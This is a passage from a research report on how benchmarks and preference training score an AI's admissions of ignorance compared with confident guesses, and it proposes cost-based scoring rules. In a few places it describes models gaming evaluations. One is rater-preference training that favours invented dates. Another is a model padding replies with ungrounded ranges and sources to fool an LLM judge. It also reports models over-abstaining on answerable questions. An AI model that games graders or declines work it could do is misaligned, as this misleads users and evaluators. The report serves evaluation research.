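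### What happens when raters prefer confidence

In a 1992 survey by Gerrity and colleagues, some doctors hid their uncertainty because it might dissatisfy or confuse the patient. The UK General Medical Council tells doctors to explain when they're unsure of a diagnosis, but *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* notes that they don't always do so.

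Training on people's ratings can teach a model the same habit. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the kind of data developers use for this training, in which people choose between two replies, and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

Developers often turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ashktorab and colleagues also used to rank their chatbot replies. It gives each reply a score so that

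chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters compare the false date "1931" with the range "between 1920 and 1938". Raters who spot the error always choose the range, and those who miss it choose the date 80% of the time. If 30% of raters spot the error, the date wins 0.7 × 80% = 56% of comparisons and scores about 0.24 higher than the range, so training would favour the invented date. The range wins only if more than 37.5% of raters spot the error.

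In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people named the planted fault 30% to 38% of the time, even though they could find it by comparing the answer with a short list of requirements. A false opening year is harder to spot without a source. Raters with an answer key would catch the false year every time, but they still might not notice whether the advice to call the highway department was good.

Raters can be biased towards confidence and still like some admissions of ignorance. Ashktorab and colleagues' participants generally preferred a chatbot that acknowledged a misunderstanding to one that carried on regardless. But people may reward a list of possibilities because it looks helpful, whether or not it contains the right answer. Asking for the rating after the user has called the highway department would be more reliable, but slower and more expensive.

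### What the experiments haven't separated

In the experiments by Kim, Villavicencio, Sohn and their colleagues, the system always gave an answer, even when the answer was doubtful. Their results therefore apply to hedged guesses and can't show how people react when a model declines to guess. They also provide little evidence about the separate parts of a useful admission, because the most relevant experiments either changed several things at once or left out the part in question.

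| Content | Nearest experiment | Why its effect remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible answers | Bhise and colleagues | No group read both "not sure" and a list |
| A range, and how narrow it is | None of these | No experiment compared a wide range with a narrow one |
| A suggested check | Mei and colleagues | The tool also marked, ranked and explained the doubts |
| Evidence that would settle the question | None of these | No experiment included it |
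| The reason the model doesn't know | Kim and colleagues | The wording only hinted at a reason |
| A clarifying question | Zheng and colleagues | The answers also fitted people's preferences better |

A better experiment would test eight versions of a reply. Each would start with "I don't know the year" and then include or omit each of three things: a range of years, a suggested way to check, and a description of the evidence that would settle the question. Participants would rate the reply and the model, then have time to look for the answer. The researchers would record what participants checked and whether they got the answer right.

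Such an experiment would need about 700 people, 350 who see a given part of the reply and 350 who don't, to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who make a check. Since each part appears in half of the eight versions, the same 700 people would be enough to test all three parts. Testing whether the parts work better together would require more people.

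## How do current tests score an admission of ignorance?

Most tests give an admission of ignorance the same score as a wrong answer. Some newer ones score it higher, but nearly all of these give a bare "I don't know" as much credit as a reply that also narrows down the possible answers or suggests a way to check. The main exceptions are medical tests that grade replies against a list of criteria.

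### Why guessing pays on most tests

Tests usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. An abstention always scores 0, but at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0.

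If a model has narrowed the county bridge's opening date to 19 equally likely years, it scores about 0.05 on average by picking one. It scores 0 for "I don't know" or "between 1920 and 1938", because the answer key contains only 1927. Web search doesn't change this, since a model can still guess if the search fails.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two popular leaderboards. The other two were influential benchmarks, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge.

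The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or missing information gets 5 or 6. A reply that only admits ignorance could therefore score below one that invents a date. A more useful admission might get 5 or 6, because the grader could treat it as a fair reply with missing information.

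Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. A model that makes up every answer and gives each one 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more tests for invented answers won't solve the problem. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The one that guesses will score higher on nearly every major benchmark, and one specialised test that favours the other won't make up for that. The paper proposes changing the major benchmarks instead.

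### Stating the price of a mistake

Their proposal is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than t.

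| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score whenever confidence exceeded 67%.

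Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Many earlier tests of language models also penalised errors but didn't state the size of the penalty, so it was unclear whether a model that was 60% sure should answer. If the instructions state the confidence target, testers can repeat the questions with different targets and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

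The proposal would reward honest abstention but wouldn't make it more informative. Kalai and colleagues say that a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, which for the bridge would often be a range, but they don't assign a score to ranges. They acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that models can also express doubt by leaving out details or asking questions.

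### Do models respond to announced payoffs?

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model how its answers will be scored changes its behavior without further training. The main prompt gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, or p is above 0.7. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

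Zong and colleagues then made the model give a best guess on every question where it had abstained, to check whether it had abstained on the right ones. The abstention had prevented an error if the guess was wrong, and the model had over-abstained if the guess was right. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
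|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

Simply inviting "I don't know" made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its right answers. The effect was larger on a small Llama model, which answered only 0.2% of the questions, compared with 45% under I-CALM.

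The fairest comparison is with the confidence cut-off, which Zong and colleagues set so that the model answered as many questions as it did under I-CALM. They scored each method by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of errors withheld. I-CALM scored 8% worse than the cut-off for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for a Gemini model and 78% better for Llama, an average improvement of 28.7%.

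The models also didn't follow the payoffs exactly. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was more than 99% sure. Instead, the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 29%. With that reward, the highest-scoring strategy was never to answer, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. A stated target can therefore make a model more cautious without making it apply the intended threshold.

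### Tests of factual knowledge that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The model answers from memory, and its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5, although the model is told only that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

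When Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8 out of 100. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

These scores now depend heavily on abstention. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher because it makes far fewer errors. The approximate breakdown below is calculated from the published scores, Claude's accuracy, and Gemini's error rate on the questions it doesn't get right.

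| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

The score doesn't reflect what else a model says when it abstains. One example in the grading instructions asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Although the right answer is Ginet, the reply counts as "not attempted" because the model said it didn't know, so it scores 0, the same as a bare abstention.

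Leaving out "I don't know" could lower the score. If the model says only "between 1920 and 1938", the grader might call it partly right, which also scores 0, or wrong, which scores −1. Another example in the instructions marks "1.5" wrong because the full version number is 1.5.0. The model also has little room for a useful admission, since the instructions ask for just the answer with no explanation.

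### Does the model abstain on the right questions?

A score that penalizes errors depends on both how much a model knows and how well it judges what it knows. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that judgment separately, with a score they call the Refusal Index. Like Zong and colleagues, they first let the model abstain and then made it answer the questions it had skipped.

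This gives the number of right and wrong answers among the questions the model skipped and among those it answered. A statistical model uses these four counts to estimate the correlation between how likely the tested model is to abstain on a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. A score of 1 means that the tested model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong. A score of 0 means that abstention is unrelated to difficulty.

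The researchers used four prompts to make models more or less cautious. The Refusal Index changed much less than other scores did, so telling a model to be careful made it abstain more often but did little to improve its choice of which questions to decline. Claude models scored highest on the index among the 16 models tested, which are now more than a year old. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the differences between models.

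Models did worse when they had to rely on poor documents. The average index for five models was 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, but 0.24 when the test included documents that contradicted each other.

Pan and colleagues leave out partly correct answers to make grading more reliable. As a result, the index can't distinguish a model that has narrowed the bridge's opening date to a 19-year range from one that has no idea when it opened. Both abstain, and both will probably name the wrong year when forced to guess.

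### One judge for every kind of admission

The tests described so far mostly use questions with known answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, for example because the answer is unknown, a detail is missing, or the premise is false. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give their dog, which has a prescription for 5 mg/kg, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

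An LLM judge reads each reply and decides whether it is an abstention. Its instructions accept a wide range of replies:

- "I don't know", or an explanation of why the model can't answer
- a request for the missing detail
- a separate answer for each possible meaning of the question
- a correction of a false premise
- an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date

This is a sensible way to find out whether a model has noticed a problem, but the judge can only answer yes or no. The instructions describe an abstention as "ideally pointing to the source of uncertainty", but a reply that does this gets no extra credit. The judge must also ignore accuracy. For the bridge, "I don't know", "Sources differ", the range with the register, and "I don't know, but probably between 1850 and 1870" should therefore all get a yes, even though the last would send the user to the wrong decades.

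The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies, so small differences between models mean little.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Results varied widely between sets of questions. Models recognised nearly all the unknowable questions in one set, but almost never abstained on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Making a model larger had almost no effect on how well it abstained. Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on, often because they invented the missing details. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers.

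Several later papers reuse or adapt the judge's instructions, including *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), and Xie and colleagues' study of unnecessary searching. This makes their results easier to compare, but it also leaves the same gap in their scoring.

Some papers have changed what the judge measures. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds "making assumptions" to the signs of abstention, so a model that states its assumption can score higher than one that silently picks one meaning of a question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses a second judge to check whether the reply detects the missing condition. That comes closer to grading content, because "I don't know" alone doesn't show that the model identified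 what was missing.

### How newer models do

Newer tests show that many current models can recognise missing evidence, but some also abstain when they could have answered. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answer questions about how land changed over four decades of satellite images, and can reply "insufficient evidence". The table compares how often they gave this reply when the evidence was insufficient and when the task was to recognise something in the images.

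| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0% |

A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra first. On the recognition questions, both models typically gave up after two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image. Their answer of "insufficient evidence" honestly described what they had seen, but they could have examined more evidence.

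*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. With the right option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models. Some abstentions with the right option present may have been appropriate, since a model that can't answer the question should abstain either way. But the small rise suggests most models seldom detected that none of the options was right.

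Models that carry out tasks may also need to stop before doing something the evidence doesn't support. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), success on tasks where the model should hold back ranged from 49% for Kimi K2.5 to 79% for Claude Opus 4.7. In most failures, the model had seen the relevant evidence but went ahead anyway.

### Rubrics that give credit for content

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with its own score, so it can reward the separate parts of a reply. OpenAI's HealthBench test uses rubrics to score replies in 5,000 conversations about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 48,562 criteria in total. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

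Two of HealthBench's seven themes relate directly to admissions of ignorance. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), one tests whether the model notices when important details are missing and asks for them. The other tests whether it expresses suitable uncertainty when the case is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains medical models with rubrics, gives an example in which a user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. A reply loses 10 points if it says that the tea works as well as other antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea may help mood but isn't enough on its own, and 7 for discussing the clinical trials while making clear that the effects are uncertain. On these three criteria, "I don't know" scores 0, while an admission of uncertainty that includes both explanations scores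 15.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a general scale from 1 to 5 instead of separate criteria for each question. A generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" gets 2. A reply that names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets 3. To get 5, a reply must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and explain the main causes of doubt. Where relevant, it must also suggest a proportionate next step or explain why the question can't currently be settled. The long reply about the bridge would score well on this scale, but "Sources differ" would not.

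The drawback is that someone has to judge which content is useful, and experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of doctors disagreeing about a criterion were 2.55 times as high when missing information could have reduced the uncertainty, but no higher when the uncertainty was irreducible. Doctors may therefore disagree most about the cases where asking for information would be most helpful, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

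The table compares how different tests score a confident error, a bare abstention and a useful admission. None of them uses the information-gain formula, which would give credit for a narrower range, or the sufficiency test, which would check whether the requested evidence would settle the question.

| Test | Confident error | Bare abstention | Useful admission | Gain from the added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
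| Right-or-wrong scoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Confidence target of 0.75 | −3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| I-CALM's announced payoffs | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | None |
| AA-Omniscience | −1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Refusal Index | Counts as an error | Counts as a refusal | Counts as a refusal | None |
| AbstentionBench | Not an abstention | Abstention | Abstention | None |
| WildBench (1–10) | Possibly 5–6 | Possibly 3–4 | Depends on the grader | Possibly a few points |
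| Three criteria on saffron tea | −10 | 0 | Up to 15 | Up to 15 points |
| Proposed clinical rubric (1–5) | – | 2 for a generic hedge | Up to 5 | Up to 3 points |

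## What scoring rule would separate useful admissions from empty ones?

A good scoring rule gives an admission of ignorance more points than a bare abstention, but only if the information it adds is true and saves the asker effort. Examiners have worked on a simpler version of this problem for decades, because candidates in multiple-choice exams often know some options are wrong without knowing which is right.

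We can compare three of their solutions with one question, which asks whether the county bridge opened in 1912, 1927, 1931 or 1954. The candidate has read about the 1938 flood and the county's first concrete arches, so they can rule out 1912 and 1954 but can't choose between 1931 and 1927, the correct answer.

### Formula scoring

Formula scoring takes off a fraction of a point for each wrong answer:

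score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (options per question − 1)

Under formula scoring with four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point and a blank scores 0. Frary (1988) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* that the formula assumes candidates either know the answer or guess blindly. A blind guess is right one time in four, so on average the penalties cancel the points gained by luck.

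The candidate who has ruled out two options should guess. They'll be right half the time, so they average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × ⅓, or about 0.33, compared with 0 for a blank. Examiners once told candidates not to guess if they were unsure, and those who followed this advice lost marks. Most instructions now encourage candidates to guess whenever they can rule out an option.

Formula scoring therefore discourages only guesses made in complete ignorance. It also hides what the candidate knew, because a guess scores either 1 or −⅓ whether it was between two options or among four. A penalty doesn't always help examiners tell who knows enough to pass, either. Lunander (2025) found that on true-false tests a penalty makes little difference if a candidate is about equally sure of every answer.

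Some candidates leave questions blank when they should guess. Frary cites studies in which people went back to questions they had skipped and got more of them right than chance would predict. In *Decision making under internal uncertainty*, candidates answered more or fewer questions depending on whether the rules presented scores as gains or losses, although answering everything was the best strategy either way. GPT-5 mini was similarly inconsistent when Zong and colleagues changed its payoffs.

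### Elimination testing

In 1956, Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed letting candidates cross out every option they believe is wrong. On a four-option question, candidates gain a third of a point for each wrong option they cross out and lose a full point if they cross out the right answer.

The candidate crosses out 1912 and 1954 and scores 0.67 for certain. If they also crossed out one of the other two at random, they would score 1 half the time and −0.33 the other half, for an average of 0.33. Admitting doubt therefore scores twice as much, on average, as guessing. In general, crossing out an option that has probability q of being right changes the score by (1 − q) ÷ 3 − q on average, so it raises the average score only if q is below 25%.

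The penalty is essential because guessing would otherwise earn marks. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* examines a version in which a candidate who crosses out the right answer scores 0 on that question. Someone who knows nothing can then cross out two of four options at random. The right answer remains half the time, so they average a third of the maximum score.

Examiners also complain that the original scoring raises marks. Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013), in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, had 176 students answer the same questions by elimination and by picking one option, with penalties both times. First-year students averaged 48% by elimination and 44% by picking one option, and second-years averaged 38% and 35%.

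Arnold and Arnold's adapted version avoids this. It gives 0.11 for crossing out one wrong option, 0.33 for two and 1 for all three, and takes off 0.33 if the right answer is among those crossed out. The candidate's honest reply now scores 0.33, exactly what they would average by guessing between 1927 and 1931. If they think 1927 is even slightly more likely, picking it scores higher on average.

A nervous student may still prefer a guaranteed 0.33, but training a model favours whatever scores best on average, so the original scoring is the better pattern for training. Higher marks do no harm there because only the replies' relative scores matter.

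Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, analysed six exam methods and showed that misinformed candidates, who rule out the right answer by mistake, always have a lower expected score than completely ignorant ones. A rule for models should score misinformation below ignorance too, so that "between 1850 and 1870" scores below "I don't know" when the true date is outside that range.

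### Probability answers and proper scoring rules

De Finetti (1965) had candidates give a probability for each option. For example, a candidate unsure whether the answer is 1927 or 1931 could put 50% on each. The score depends on p, the probability they assigned to the right answer.

The simplest score is p itself, which would be 0.5. But Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, point out that this rewards exaggeration. Suppose the candidate thinks 1927 is 60% likely and 1931 is 40% likely. On average, saying so earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but claiming certainty about 1927 earns 0.60.

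A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Under such a rule, people get their highest expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe. One example for four options is

score = 1 + log₄ p

Certainty in the right answer scores 1, and an even spread over all four options scores 0. The candidate who is split evenly between two options scores 0.5, which is also what the information-gain formula gives for narrowing four options to two.

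Candidates maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a candidate believes 1927 has probability b, and assigns it x and 1931 the remaining 1 − x, their expected score increases with b log x + (1 − b) log(1 − x). The expected score's slope in x is proportional to b ÷ x − (1 − b) ÷ (1 − x), which is zero only when x equals b.

A candidate who puts 0% on the right answer receives an infinite penalty. Exams can't use that, so Poizner and colleagues use a version of the rule with a minimum score.

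The table shows how a candidate who leans 60% to 40% towards 1927 would do under each method.

| Method | Honest reply | Average score | Average score for committing to 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scoring | Leave it blank | 0 | 0.47 |
| Elimination, original scoring | Cross out 1912 and 1954 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Elimination, adapted scoring | Cross out 1912 and 1954 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Probabilities, score equal to p | 60% and 40% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
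| Probabilities, logarithmic score | 60% and 40% | 0.51 | Unlimited loss |

Only the original elimination scoring and the logarithmic rule favour the honest reply.

Language models mostly face open questions. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, argue that these leave no less room for guessing than multiple-choice questions do. A candidate who thinks of two possible answers has in effect written their own multiple-choice question, with a third option for any answer they haven't thought of. A model that gives probabilities for 1927 and 1931 should therefore reserve some probability for other years.

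### What candidates do with these methods

*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) compared seven methods on tests in four subjects. Candidates used the methods' special features surprisingly often. More able candidates judged their own knowledge better on average, so they could gain more from the methods. No method was best in every subject.

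Medical students in Belgium used elimination just as readily. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared it with formula scoring in real exams taken by 683 students. One year group had elimination in paediatrics and formula scoring in gynaecology, and the other had the reverse. In every elimination exam, more than 95% of students indicated at least once that they were torn between options, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of questions. The share of students who left at least one question blank was 28 percentage points lower under elimination than under formula scoring.

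These students had the adapted scoring, under which showing doubt can never raise the expected mark. They may have valued a guaranteed score, or liked being able to say what they knew. Average marks didn't differ once the researchers took ability and gender into account.

Probabilities are harder to use well. Poizner and colleagues gave 507 students fact sheets on obscure topics, such as Kentucky rifles, that ruled out a set number of the five answers to each question. The students then picked one answer, ranked all five or gave probabilities. A test that asked students to pick one answer would have needed about one and a half times as many questions to measure knowledge as reliably as one that used rankings or probabilities.

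The probabilities measured the students' knowledge about as well as rankings did, and only after the researchers left out two students who had misunderstood the system or not cooperated. In theory, the probabilities should have measured it perfectly. A model with poor probabilities can also misuse a proper scoring rule, because the rule removes the reason to exaggerate but doesn't give the model the ability to judge its own accuracy.

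### A score based on the asker's costs

None of these exam methods gives credit for knowing where to look. That makes sense in an exam, where candidates can't consult outside sources. But someone who asks a model about the bridge can call the highway department, so a score for models should count the effort a good pointer saves.

A scoring rule could rate each reply by the loss the asker can expect from it. Klinger, in *Experimental Validation of Learning Accomplishment*, uses expected loss, the harm from an error weighted by its probability, to determine how sure a candidate must be before making a definite choice. The same calculation works for the asker. The figures below are invented for illustration.

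Suppose finding the date unaided takes 60 minutes, and a good pointer, such as the name of the right register, cuts this to 10. A wrong date causes 60 minutes' worth of damage, and the asker still needs 60 minutes to find the right one.

| Reply | Cost to the asker | Minutes saved compared with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right date | 0 | 60 |
| Good pointer | 10 | 50 |
| "I don't know" | 60 | 0 |
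| Wrong date | 120 | −60 |

The last column can serve as the score. Dividing it by 60 gives 1, 0.83, 0 and −1, which is the ternary reward with a fourth value, 0.83, for a useful admission.

A guess with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 120 × (1 − p). This is below 60, the penalty for a bare abstention, if p is above 0.5, but it is below 10, the penalty for the pointer, only if p is above about 0.92. So a model that is 80% sure of 1927 should guess if its only alternative is "I don't know", but should give the pointer if it has a good one. If a test scores both admissions as 0, the model learns to guess in either case.

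The model can give both a guess and a place to check it, as in "probably 1927, and the county register should confirm it". The asker can then decide whether to spend the 10 minutes checking. In this example, they should check unless the chance that 1927 is right is above 0.92. A rule that scores only the date would give the model no credit for naming the register.

Pointers can also be wrong. Let r be the probability that the pointer is good. If it is obviously wrong, for example because the department has no such register, the asker loses 10 minutes and then searches for 60. The pointer's expected loss is 10 + 60 × (1 − r) minutes, and a guess beats it if p is above (5 + 6r) ÷ 12.

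A misleading pointer is worse. If the register lists the year of a rebuilding and the asker believes it, they lose 10 minutes and then the full 120 for a wrong date. A guess then beats the pointer if p is above r − 1/12, but p must still be above 0.5 for the guess to beat "I don't know".

| Chance the pointer is good | Confidence a guess needs if bad pointers fail obviously | Confidence a guess needs if bad pointers mislead |
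|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the bottom right cell, the pointer is worse than a bare abstention, so the guess only has to beat the abstention. A pointer that would mislead the reader if it were bad is worse than abstaining when its chance of being good is below 58%. If a bad pointer would fail obviously, it wastes little time, so it is worth giving as long as its chance of being good is at least 17%.

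Invented references fall between these cases. If the asker wastes a full hour on a book that doesn't exist, the pointer needs at least a 55% chance of being good. Topaz and colleagues tested five models first released in 2026, and about 35% of the models' replies gave invented references. On average, these models would meet that threshold, but the worst models would not.

The same method can score a range of years, and its scores can differ from those of the information-gain formula. Suppose the asker has to look through 57 years of newspapers, at about a minute a year. Narrowing this to 19 years saves around 38 minutes, and narrowing the 19 years to one saves only 18 more. The formula gives the first step 27% of the total credit and the second 73%, because it measures the proportion by which each step narrows the range, not the minutes saved. It suits an asker who needs the exact year and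 has no way of searching, while scoring by time saved suits one who can search the newspapers.

### Three ways to grade a reply

To apply such a score, graders must decide whether a pointer is good and how much it helps. A rubric lists qualities a reply should have, such as naming a specific source. A reference list records acceptable contents for each question, such as the county register and any range of up to 30 years that includes 1927. In a reader test, graders give the reply to someone who doesn't know the answer and measure whether and how quickly they find it.

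The table shows how each would probably treat four replies, assuming the bridge has a date carved under its east parapet and this isn't on the reference list.

| Reply | Rubric | Reference list | Reader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask the highway department for the bridge register." | High | High | High |
| "Probably 1850 to 1870. See *Concrete Bridges of the County*." (invented book) | High, unless the judge checks | Low | Low |
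| "Look for a date carved under the east parapet." | High | Low | High |
| Ten possible sources, with the register ninth | High | High, unless bad suggestions cost points | Low |

#### Rubrics

A general rubric takes far less work to write than separate criteria for each question, like HealthBench's, because the same rubric can cover thousands of questions.

An LLM judge that sees only the rubric and the reply can check whether the reply names a source, but not whether the source exists or contains the answer. It may also give full marks to a fluent paragraph about archives in general. A model could exploit this by adding a range, a source and a sentence about what evidence would settle the question to every reply, even without grounds for them. A judge with web search would catch many invented books, but it couldn't check what a paper register contains.

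#### Reference lists

A reference list lets the judge check content, but someone has to research every question first. For the bridge, that means calling the highway department, looking at the register and finding the newspaper report. They would also have to update the list as offices close and web pages move.

The judge then makes different errors. It may reject a good suggestion, such as the carved date, because the list omits it, or accept a near match, such as the county's road register instead of its bridge register. Rejecting good suggestions would train a model to name only obvious sources. A person could reduce this error by reviewing suggestions that several models make but the list omits.

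The easiest way to cheat is to name many sources in the hope that one is on the grader's list. Elimination testing would have the same loophole without its penalty, and the remedy is similar. The grader can take off points for each bad suggestion or count only the first suggestion. Counting only the first is simpler, and most people will try the top suggestion before the others anyway.

#### Reader tests

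A reader test comes closest to measuring what the asker gains, and it can directly provide the minutes for the cost table. It needs a comparison group that gets only "I don't know", because some readers would find the answer quickly without help.

The number of readers needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose readers' search times typically vary by 20 minutes either side of the average. Three or four readers per reply would usually be enough to show that a pointer saves 50 minutes. The tester would need about 63 readers per pointer to tell apart two that differ by 10 minutes. Testing with people is therefore practical for separating useful admissions from empty ones, but not for ranking thousands of fairly good ones.

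Language models are much cheaper readers than people, and some training systems already use them. But a strong model may already know the date, which makes every reply look equally useless, and a weak one may fail to follow advice that any person could follow. Neither can visit the bridge, so the tester has to supply a simulated archive or stick to questions that can be answered online.

Scoring speed alone would reward a model for stating a false date so confidently that the reader accepts it at once. The test must therefore also penalize a wrong final answer for all the harm it would cause. Even then, a model trained against one reader model might learn phrasing that helps only that reader, so testers should occasionally replace the reader model with another model or with people.

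A tester can also combine the methods. A reader test on a few hundred questions could measure how many minutes each kind of content saves, and the tester could use those figures as weights in a rubric or reference list, which take less work to apply. If naming a type of institution saved almost no time, for instance, the tester should stop awarding points for it.

### Askers with different stakes

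The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.92 apply to one imaginary asker. Two others, also with invented numbers, have different stakes. A casual reader would spend at most 5 minutes finding the date, and would lose only 1 minute more by believing a wrong date than by never learning it. Someone ordering a bronze plaque would lose the equivalent of 600 minutes from an error, plus the time needed to find the right date.

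| Asker | A guess beats "I don't know" above | A guess beats the pointer above |
|---|---|---|
| Casual reader | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Original asker | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Plaque buyer | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The casual reader would never spend 10 minutes on the pointer, so it is worth nothing to them and their two thresholds are the same. If a model is 70% sure of 1927, the casual reader wants the guess and the plaque buyer wants the register. A single fixed penalty for wrong answers must therefore reward the wrong response for one of them. A test can avoid this by stating the penalty with each question, as confidence targets do, but real users seldom say how much a wrong answer would matter.

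A score for stated probabilities can serve both. Suppose the model gives a probability q that 1927 is right, and each asker uses the date only if q is above their own threshold, t. With costs scaled to match that threshold, using a wrong date costs t and ignoring a right one costs 1 − t. If askers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average cost is

- (1 − q)² ÷ 2 if 1927 is right
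- q² ÷ 2 if it is wrong

This is a form of the quadratic score, another proper scoring rule, so the model minimizes the average loss for this whole group by stating its honest probability. It needs no information about who is asking.

The rule still depends on the assumption that askers' thresholds are evenly spread, but this is milder than assuming a single threshold for everyone, and it suits a varied public. The logarithmic rule gives much more weight to people with thresholds near 0 or 1, so it is a better choice if many users resemble the plaque buyer. The same method could score a model's pointers if the model gave a probability that the register lists the right year.

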